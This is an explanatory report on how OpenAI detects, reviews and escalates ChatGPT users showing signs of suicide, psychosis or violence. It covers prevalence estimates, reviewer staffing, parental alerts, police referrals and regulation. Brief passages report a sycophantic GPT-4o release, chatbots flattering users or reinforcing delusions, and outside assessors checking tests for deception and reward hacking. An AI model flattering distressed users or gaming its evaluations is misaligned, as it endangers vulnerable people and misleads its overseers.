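Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to police. This policy was apparently still in place in April 2026, when OpenAI described police referrals only for harm to others. In the most serious self-harm cases, ChatGPT urges users to call for emergency help, but they have to make the call themselves.

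Human review at OpenAI developed mainly as a way to enforce rules. Reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and decide whether the user broke a policy or might become violent. They can close an account, and users can appeal. This process suits cases where someone is planning an attack, but closing a suicidal person's account could take away a source of support when they most need it. Reviewers who handle distress therefore need different options and training.

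Users can also report harmful replies. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sending 20 reports through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. OpenAI answered one. Twenty reports from a single account are a small sample, but a company that cannot monitor everything should at least read the reports users send.

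### How common the warning signs are

To staff these steps, a company has to know how many users are at risk. Prevalence is the share of users or messages that show a given sign of risk in a given period. OpenAI published its first prevalence estimates in October 2025.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15%, counting explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.05%, counting explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
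| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among a billion weekly users, these rates would mean 700,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The two suicide figures measure different things. The share of users leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, so the number with any sign of them is probably higher.

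OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each sign and used software to look for them in real conversations. It warned that small differences in measurement could change the results considerably, and a simple example shows how much. Suppose that 0.15% of users really show signs of suicidal planning. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag

0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1% × 99.85% ≈ 0.235%

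of all users, which is more than half as many again as the true figure. Researchers who know the detector's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

With the correct rates, the formula gives 0.15%. But if the researchers assume a false-alarm rate of 0.15% when it is really 0.1%, they get about 0.09%, which undercounts the people at risk by more than a third. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, so outsiders cannot tell how uncertain the estimates are.

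The detection rate is especially hard to measure because staff have to find the cases that the software missed. In this example, the detector misses 150,000 of the 1.5 million people at risk. Clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 6,700 randomly chosen unflagged users to find one person it missed.

The estimates cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since many of these users would have been in distress anyway. They also miss people who hide their intentions and may include some who are writing fiction.

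OpenAI's figures are more than a year old. The company has changed its default model and safeguards several times since, and it cautioned that its estimates might change materially. Michigan Public was still citing the 0.15% figure in August 2026. No large developer, including OpenAI, appears to have published a more recent estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning. An annual figure, calculated the same way each time, would let outsiders see whether the problem was growing.

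### Why people cannot review every flag

With a billion users, the detector in the example correctly flags 1.35 million people a week and wrongly flags about 1 million. A little over half of its flags are right, which is good for such a rare problem. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged person, the reviews take about 196,000 hours a week. That requires roughly 4,900 reviewers working 40 hours each, without allowing for holidays, training or breaks from distressing material.

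If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other users instead of 0.1%, it produces about 10 million false alarms a week. Only 12% of its flags are correct, and the company needs about 23,600 reviewers. Even 0.1% may be an underestimate. If the software judges each message separately and users send 20 messages a week, a 0.1% error rate per message would wrongly flag about 2% of users each week.

A better detector would not solve the problem on its own, because even a perfect one would flag 1.5 million people a week, and reviewing them all would take more than 3,100 reviewers. A team of 50 could review 24,000 people a week, or 1.6% of those at risk.

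OpenAI's team seems to be at the small end of this range. The Pulitzer Center's December 2026 report describes a tiny group with millions of messages to search. One former reader, whom the report calls Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. According to the headline, the team reads the darkest chats "too late to help". A delay of several days may be acceptable for fraud, but someone who is planning suicide may die before anyone reads their chat.

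Cost is a weaker excuse for not reviewing conversations than it seems. Employing 4,900 reviewers at $100,000 a year each would cost $490 million a year. If the loss from each death is $10 million, the figure used earlier to illustrate the Hand formula, review would justify that expense if it prevented 49 deaths a year, or about one in 1,800 of the roughly 90,000 suicides expected each year among a billion people. Nobody knows whether it would prevent that many, since reading a conversation helps only if someone then does something useful. The burden of review also includes the loss of privacy for more than 2 million people a week, about 1 million of whom the software flagged by mistake.

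A more realistic approach is to let software do the first reading and send people only the most urgent cases. OpenAI has already tried something similar for a different purpose. Its alignment blog describes AI judges that review millions of conversations in several languages for replies that served the user badly. The judges explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user. They found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. A similar system could summarize each case for a human reviewer, who might then need one minute per case instead of five. It could also detect slow changes, such as a delusion that grows over several weeks. Clinicians would still have to check a sample of the cases that the software did not send to reviewers.

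### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

Parental alerts and trusted contacts let OpenAI involve someone who knows the user. A parent can link their account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. The parent can then switch off some features and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but cannot read the conversations. If the software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message, push notification or all three. It shares only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and said it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

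Reviewing these cases should be manageable. Suppose that ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and that 5% of them have linked accounts. With the detector from the earlier example, about 11,700 of those teenagers would need a reviewer's attention each week, which is work for about 25 people. The 5% is a guess, but even if it is too low, OpenAI could afford several times that many reviewers. Covering nights and weekends is harder, because a teenager in crisis at 2 a.m. needs a reviewer on duty at that hour.

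Adults can nominate a trusted contact, who is notified when the user may need support. Since the user chooses the contact in advance, a notice invades their privacy much less than an unexpected call to a relative would. But the people most in need may not use this option. Someone who has withdrawn from friends may have nobody to nominate, and someone like Rottenberg, who was hiding her condition, may not want to nominate anyone.

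Delusions can make it risky to notify a user's nominated contact. A user may nominate his sister while he is well and later come to believe that she is plotting against him. A notice to her could bring help, but it could also seem to confirm his suspicions and put her in danger. Reviewers should therefore check whether the conversation mentions the contact before they send a notice.

### Working out who is under 18

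These protections depend on knowing a user's age. Many teenagers give a false date of birth, so since January 2026 OpenAI has used a model to predict age. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* lists the model's inputs: the age of the account, when and how the person uses ChatGPT, what they talk about, and the age they gave. If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT switches to the teenage version.

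The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested this with accounts it had registered to adults. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote several times that they were 13. One of ChatGPT's replies began "At 13", but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

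*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. In the meantime, it applies some extra protections, though weaker ones than teenagers get. Caution is reasonable because a message that mentions being 13 might come from a novelist or an adult remembering their childhood. The test lasted only a week, so it does not prove that the system would never have switched to the teenage protections.

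However, OpenAI had set itself a stricter standard in October 2025, when it wrote that it would "default to the under-18 experience" if it was not confident of someone's age. Leaving an account in the adult version for up to two weeks while the system gathers evidence is nearly the opposite. The stricter rule seems right for users who show signs of distress, because a child whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as an adult may go without protection during a crisis, whereas an adult whom it treats as a teenager loses some features until they verify their age.

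A company can also avoid part of the problem by not offering the product to children. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, and Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. Both companies still have to identify children who lie about their age.

### The October 2026 tests of parental alerts

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s on 7 October 2026. Its institute had tested teenagers' accounts in July and early August, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, and repeated the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

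The result that attracted most attention was that 450 prompts in a teen safety test of ChatGPT triggered only two parent alerts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. Comparing the two alerts with those 251 prompts makes the system look somewhat worse than it is, because a parent does not need a separate alert for every worrying message.

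In a second, more telling test, testers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents to talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. If the system caught even a quarter of such conversations, there would be about a 3% chance of getting no alerts from a dozen accounts. Across its wider testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. It concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

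OpenAI disputed this, telling ABC News that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The company said linking accounts can take several hours because it checks that the adult is the parent. It has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media responded that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and Fowler, who writes for the institute, says there were failures "well beyond that window".

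OpenAI's explanation is plausible for part of the result. Three hours may still fall within "several hours", and an account with weeks of history has had time to finish linking. So the pattern the institute attributes to history could be partly due to a delay in activation. Testers could settle this by linking new accounts, waiting several days without mentioning anything sensitive, and then starting a conversation about suicide.

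Tech Times UK reports that neither of the two alerts was repeated as sensitive conversations continued. Slow linking cannot explain this, because those accounts had already produced alerts. OpenAI may have decided not to send parents repeated messages, which would be reasonable for the rest of an evening but not if the child is in danger again a week later.

The delay is also a problem because a parent who links accounts out of fear for their child will assume that the alerts work immediately. OpenAI can do the identity checks and still tell the parent plainly when alerts will begin.

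The two sides also disagree about crisis referrals. Fowler reports that after the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But for prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. If each round used the 251 prompts once, the fall in hotline referrals is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new protections may not be the cause, though, since OpenAI may have changed the model in those weeks.

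OpenAI told Fried that its own, much larger dataset showed hotline resources appearing more often for users under 18. Both findings could be true if ChatGPT increasingly displays a hotline in a banner outside the reply, or if more teenagers were in distress. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing the share of flagged conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

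Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses. That gives it a reason to be lenient with OpenAI, so the funding does not obviously explain a harsh assessment of the company. However, some of OpenAI's competitors may benefit from one.

### Referring users to the police

OpenAI goes further for threats against other people, notifying the police if the risk is both imminent and credible. Reviewers first pass signs of serious harm to a smaller group, which assesses the risk against structured criteria and consults mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

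A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 changed how OpenAI applies this rule. The company had banned the attacker's account the previous June but not told the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Davis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Staff Urged Police Referral Months Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* that employees had argued for a referral but leaders did not make one. The ban stopped the attacker from using that account, but it did not reduce the danger to other people and made it harder for OpenAI to see whether that danger was growing.

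By April, OpenAI had described its criteria as flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can treat a threat as credible. This is sensible because people rarely set out a complete plan in a single conversation. But the company also has to consider how many other users look equally dangerous. Suppose there are a billion weekly users and one in a million is planning serious violence. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would flag 990 people correctly and about 100,000 by mistake, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. Someone has to judge which cases to refer to the police, and will sometimes be wrong.

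OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also did not disclose which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. The company says the referrals help disrupt violent plots and has promised a regular safety report that may contain more detail.

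For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4,900 a week. Software can recognise known abuse images with little doubt, but threats require far more judgement, and courts have not yet settled when a developer must warn a possible victim. The page also lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments, which are not referrals that OpenAI chose to make.

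OpenAI supported its claim with two news reports, one about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The accusation against him is that for two months he told ChatGPT of plans to kill his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

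If the referral was right, it may have saved a child's life. But if the lawyer is correct about the messages, investigators lacked evidence they needed. A remark can mean something different if it answers the chatbot's question or continues a story the chatbot suggested. The replies might also show that ChatGPT encouraged him, which gives OpenAI an interest in leaving them out. A developer that refers someone to the police should preserve the whole conversation and offer both sides of it through the proper legal channels.

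OpenAI has since announced a step that falls short of a referral. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the accounts of people who have several such chats. These measures prevent ChatGPT from reinforcing the fixation. But as with a ban, the person may move to another chatbot whose developer knows nothing about them, so reviewers should look at the conversation before or soon after it ends.

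### How early to step in

Developers have reason to act early because later steps often come too late. Rottenberg's family learned of her conversations only after her death, and OpenAI's employees were worried about the Tumbler Ridge account months before the attack. But each step can also harm people, and more intrusive steps do more harm.

One way to compare the steps is to ask how sure the company should be before it takes each one. If *p* is the chance that a flag is right, *b* is the benefit of acting when it is right and *c* is the harm of acting when it is wrong, the company should act when

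*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Gently asking about suicide does very little harm to someone who is not suicidal. If asking helps a suicidal user 100 times as much as it harms a user who is not, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the user is suicidal is above about 1%. If a mistaken police visit to someone's home does half as much harm as a justified visit does good, the company should be at least one-third sure that a visit is justified before calling the police. Under these assumptions, a detector whose flags are right 12% of the time is accurate enough to justify changing ChatGPT's reply but not calling the police.

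A police visit can do serious harm. In the United States, officers have shot people during welfare checks. In some countries attempting suicide is a crime, so a referral could lead to prosecution. The company may also have the wrong address, or send officers to someone who was writing a story. These risks help justify OpenAI's decision not to refer suicidal adults to the police, provided that those users get help another way. For many of them, it would be better to have a crisis service contact them, with their agreement.

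Privacy is a real objection to monitoring, but OpenAI does not apply it entirely consistently. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that people read users' chats to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those chats contain sensitive personal information. Reading a conversation for this purpose is much less intrusive than contacting the police about it. Still, if employees or contractors may read about someone's despair to improve a product, it is hard to argue that nobody should read it to help that person. Anyone who comes across such a conversation should at least have a quick way to pass it to a trained reviewer.

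The most serious objection to a lower threshold for notices is that people may stop confiding in the chatbot. Many tell it things they would not tell a doctor, because they believe nobody else will find out. Suppose a lower threshold helps 50 more people a week, but the publicity leads 1% of the 1.5 million people at risk to hide their thoughts. ChatGPT would then no longer recognise 15,000 people in need of support. If its replies would have helped just one in 300 of them, 50 people would lose that help, which cancels the gain. Nobody has measured this effect. A developer could start by asking users what they would hold back.

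Developers should not keep parental alerts secret from teenagers. According to Tech Times UK, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that ChatGPT assures teenagers it won't tell anyone about their conversations. That assurance may be false if the teenager's account is linked to a parent's. A teenager who learns this from an alarmed parent has good reason not to trust the chatbot or the adults next time. Therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, and ChatGPT could do the same when someone first mentions suicide.

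Sam Altman said in October 2026 that OpenAI relies on experts, who are themselves unsure how best to handle these crises. Reiley rejected that answer and urged the company to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died. This would help because developers see what users write but seldom learn what happens to them afterward. Families would have to agree, and other people mentioned in the conversations would need protection. Researchers would also need conversations from similar users who survived, to learn which warning signs distinguish the two groups.

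Without waiting for such a study, OpenAI could ask every parent and trusted contact who receives an alert whether the concern was justified, whether they already knew, and whether the alert helped. With a few thousand answers, the company could directly estimate for the first time how often its alerts are right, and could tell whether it was sending too many or too few.

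## Answering to regulators, auditors and the public

Most of what outsiders can demand from a well-being team is recent. Two American states now require a plan for responding to suicidal users, but no American law would require OpenAI to publish the answers if it asked parents and trusted contacts whether its alerts were right. In the European Union, ChatGPT will soon need a yearly independent audit and a risk assessment that covers mental well-being.

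### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

New York's law (State of New York, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U")*, 2025) took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) followed on 1 January 2026. Both laws require a company to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm, and the protocol must include referring them to a crisis service.

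| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those designed to simulate a sustained, humanlike relationship |
| Protocol | Must aim to prevent harmful content about suicide and self-harm; company publishes the details | Must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Notices | Known minors: every three hours, that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break. Others: only if they could mistake it for a person | Everyone: at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human |
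| Reports | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Penalty | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Both laws clearly cover Replika and Character.AI, but their coverage of general assistants is less certain. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and the state exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT remembers users' troubles and discusses them warmly, so it seems to fit the definition. OpenAI could cite a California Legislature analysis of the bill that contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with apps explicitly marketed as companions, but this argument looks weak because the enacted definition does not mention marketing.

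A general assistant has a better chance of falling outside New York's law, which exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. To count as an AI companion under the law, a system must also remember earlier conversations to personalise the interaction, keep up a dialogue about personal matters, and ask emotional questions that go beyond answering the user. Asking a user who wants help with a letter whether they are suicidal arguably meets the last condition. A model that follows clinicians' advice to ask about suicide may therefore be more likely to fall under the law. That would be a bad reason to stop asking, because the law requires little of developers.

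Neither protocol has to deal with delusions, mania or emotional reliance. New York's regular notice might help someone who believes a chatbot is alive, but not someone whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him. The laws also set no minimum success rate for the protocols.

California's yearly reports will reveal little about what happens to users in crisis. Companies must describe their protocols and count the crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, starting with 2026. The count could rise because more users were in distress, detection improved or the software made more mistakes. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals. A report like this could count each one but would not show that he died.

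According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them. Companies would also have needed regular third-party audits and had to publish summaries of the findings. Legislators removed both requirements. They kept a rule that companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", though the reports no longer include that measurement.

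New York's maximum penalty comes to about $5.5 million a year, which is trivial for a large developer. Private lawsuits under California's SB 243 could cost more, especially if a court counted each missed referral as a separate violation. SB 243 also leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that follows it can still lose a negligence case. Violating it makes such a case harder to defend, because California courts can presume negligence when a violation of a safety law causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

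Legislators in California and New York have proposed going further. California's SB 300 would amend SB 243 and comes from the same senator. The California State Senate lists TechNet, an industry group, among the bill's opponents. A New York bill from January would ban chatbot features considered unsafe for minors (New York State Senate, 2026). But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's preference for light regulation.

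### Why laws on catastrophic risk leave mental health out

California and New York have separate laws for the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 dates from September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state.

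Under both laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Suppose a flattering chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year. That would be enough deaths to meet the threshold, but encouraging a delusion is not on that list. California also requires the deaths to come from a single incident. In New York, a developer will have 72 hours to report a loss of control that injures someone, but will not have to report a user's suicide, even if an employee has read the conversation.

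Lawmakers had a sensible reason to keep these laws narrow, since a regulator that receives reports of every kind of harm may miss a warning of disaster. But they could require developers to report deaths linked to a chatbot without calling those deaths catastrophic.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. One person's death can be a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether a company has to report a suicide therefore depends on whether its chatbot contributed to it, which families and developers are already disputing in court. A cautious developer would report when a link is plausible and explain what remains uncertain.

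A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. The code names four risks for every signatory to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) lists the same four, but not mental health, in its summary of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet the code. The framework's incident response procedure may be the most useful part for a well-being team, because a user's death might have to be reported under the Act even though none of the framework's risk categories is about suicide.

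### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these services, a very large online search engine, on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks these services must assess and reduce, including harm to minors and to users' "physical and mental well-being". That wording is broad enough to include delusions and emotional reliance.

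It is unclear whether these duties apply to ordinary conversations. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine partly because it can search the web. However, a conversation with ChatGPT about suicide may not trigger a web search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. But they point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

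The case for including chat seems stronger to the extent that the same model answers both kinds of message in the same window, often within one conversation. Snapchat's users can more easily tell when they have moved from public posts to private messages. Until the Commission or a court decides, OpenAI would be wise to include chat in its first assessment. It already runs most of the necessary tests, and the European Union's *Digital Services Act* allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

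Article 41 of the DSA, reproduced in the European Union's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires a company to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and resources to do its job. The head of this function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body, the company's top decision-makers, and can warn them about risks. The company cannot remove the head without that body's approval. The compliance staff must ensure that the company identifies and properly reports risks and takes reasonable measures against them.

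This role resembles the executive responsible for mental-health risk that OpenAI lacked in April 2025, but the head of compliance cannot stop a release and is not required to know anything about psychiatry. If the provider is a European subsidiary, the head could report to that company's directors while executives in San Francisco choose which model to launch. OpenAI could address this by including the head in the meetings where it decides on releases and sending the head's warnings to its main board.

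Each year the company must also pay for an independent audit. The auditor cannot have sold the company other services on the same subjects in the previous 12 months, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't.

These rules are much stricter than anything in SB 243. But the auditor judges compliance, and a company could have an orderly process for assessing a badly designed test. For mental health, the audit team should include clinicians who regrade a sample of real replies, and the company's data protection staff should decide how to hide users' identities.

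### Human takeover in China's draft rules

China's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike chatbots in December 2025. Under the draft, if a user clearly expressed an intention to commit suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to try to reach a guardian or emergency contact.

The proposal addresses a weakness of American companion laws, which let a company refer the same person to a hotline indefinitely. But it would be very hard to carry out at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates implied that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If each takeover lasted 20 minutes, OpenAI would need 10,000 trained people working 40 hours a week. The draft's requirement to contact someone close to the user also removes a choice that OpenAI leaves to adults.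 A workable version might offer users a conversation with a trained person and require intervention only when danger seemed immediate.

### Inquiries by American regulators

Regulators can also obtain information without a new law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies (Character.AI's parent), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they tested for and monitored harm to children and teenagers, and how they made money from users' engagement.

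The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to answer its questions, so a well-being team's test results can reach the government even if nobody has sued. The agency can later use the answers in an enforcement case.

That December, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other developers about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They warned the companies about a harm that the California and New York companion laws omit, delusions, and so made it harder for the companies to argue later that such harm was unforeseeable, although a letter cannot compel a company to change its model. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on evidence from inside the company and on older consumer protection powers. Those powers let an attorney general act against a company that has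 misled customers about its product's safety, without waiting for a law about chatbots.

### What OpenAI has offered to disclose

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the report will cover the second half of 2026, and OpenAI will update it every six months. The company plans to explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to problems, and to include anonymised examples and data.

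The report may contain little about suicide or delusions. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the report's subject as violence prevention, and OpenAI announced it alongside new limits on information about weapons. OpenAI could add figures on users in distress without inventing a new process, since it published estimates of their prevalence in 2025. It already releases half-yearly counts of other sensitive matters, such as the 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026.

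The most useful additions would describe what happened after the software flagged someone. For example, OpenAI could report how many flags people reviewed, how many notices it sent to parents and trusted contacts, and how long each step took. It should publish the longest delays as well as the median. If 90 of 100 parents hear within 30 minutes and the other ten wait two days, the median is still 30 minutes or less.

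OpenAI has also let outside assessors into the company to examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, introduces assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices. Transluce staff will check how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

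These subjects don't include mental health, although manipulation overlaps with it. This is a missed opportunity, because Transluce had published its large study of how models treat people in crisis three months earlier. With similar access, it could compare OpenAI's internal scores for delusions with its own and check whether the company's graders overlook the same failures.

The assessors also have narrower access than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised outside evaluators in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches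 them and whom the company has not approved.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems fair. OpenAI was not legally required to admit anyone, and six weeks with internal tests can reveal a lot.

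Assessors who cannot read a developer's internal Slack messages could miss important evidence about risks to users' mental health. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, employees discussed sycophancy on Slack, while the formal test results looked good. An assessor who saw only those results would probably have concluded that the model was ready.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because criminals could exploit it as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense when a model mishandles suicidal users, because parents and clinicians could act on that information immediately and few people would use it to cause harm. A short period to correct factual errors should be enough in most such cases.

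### The case for outside proof

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times in October 2025 that the public should not have to take the company's word that it had dealt with the mental-health problems linked to ChatGPT. He wanted OpenAI to publish its measurements on a regular schedule.

Regular figures would be a large improvement, but a company that calculates its own can still report progress by changing a definition or a detector. An outsider therefore needs to check at least a sample, for example by running the old and new detectors on the same conversations and publishing the difference. This would show how much of an apparent fall was real.

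Laura Reiley has called for researchers to study the conversations of users who have died, which raises a harder privacy question. According to Giacomazzo, Altman refuses to release such conversations without the users' consent. Reiley called his appeal to privacy "a little rich" because technology companies depend on personal information, and wrote that researchers had been asking for this kind of data.

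Altman's objection deserves more weight than she gives it. Some people, like Reiley's daughter, confide in a chatbot while hiding their distress from those around them, and they might not want strangers to read what they wrote. But confidential research would not make their conversations public, and a promise of privacy after death helps users less if it prevents anyone from learning how to avoid similar deaths.

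OpenAI could ask living users whether researchers may study their conversations if they die, much as people decide whether to become organ donors. It could accept consent from close relatives of users who have already died, particularly when the family has the transcript. Researchers could then work in a secure room at the company without taking copies away. OpenAI has set up a secure on-site environment for its embedded assessors, so the practical obstacles can be overcome.

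Developers can also object that thousands of conversations might reveal trade secrets about how their safeguards work. The DSA has a procedure for such disputes when researchers vetted by a national regulator request data to study systemic risks. The company has 15 days to object that disclosure would expose confidential information or weaken security, and if it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

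Researchers are already using these rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers can request only publicly accessible data, which will help little with ChatGPT because most conversations are private.

A well-designed request could avoid transcripts. Researchers might ask what share of EU users the software flagged for suicidal planning each month, how many of them saw a hotline, and how many were flagged again within a week. From these figures, they could tell whether a change in the model coincided with a change among its users, though they could not judge the quality of ChatGPT's replies.

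### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites them to report violations of AI safety law, intentional violations of the company's safety policies, and retaliation, as well as misconduct it does not list.

That invitation matters because many mental-health concerns involve no violation. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no policy against releasing a model that its testers found slightly off. Contractors have a more awkward route, because OpenAI tells them to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI staff. A contractor who reads flagged conversations and thinks they are reviewed too slowly would have to persuade their employer to criticise its client.

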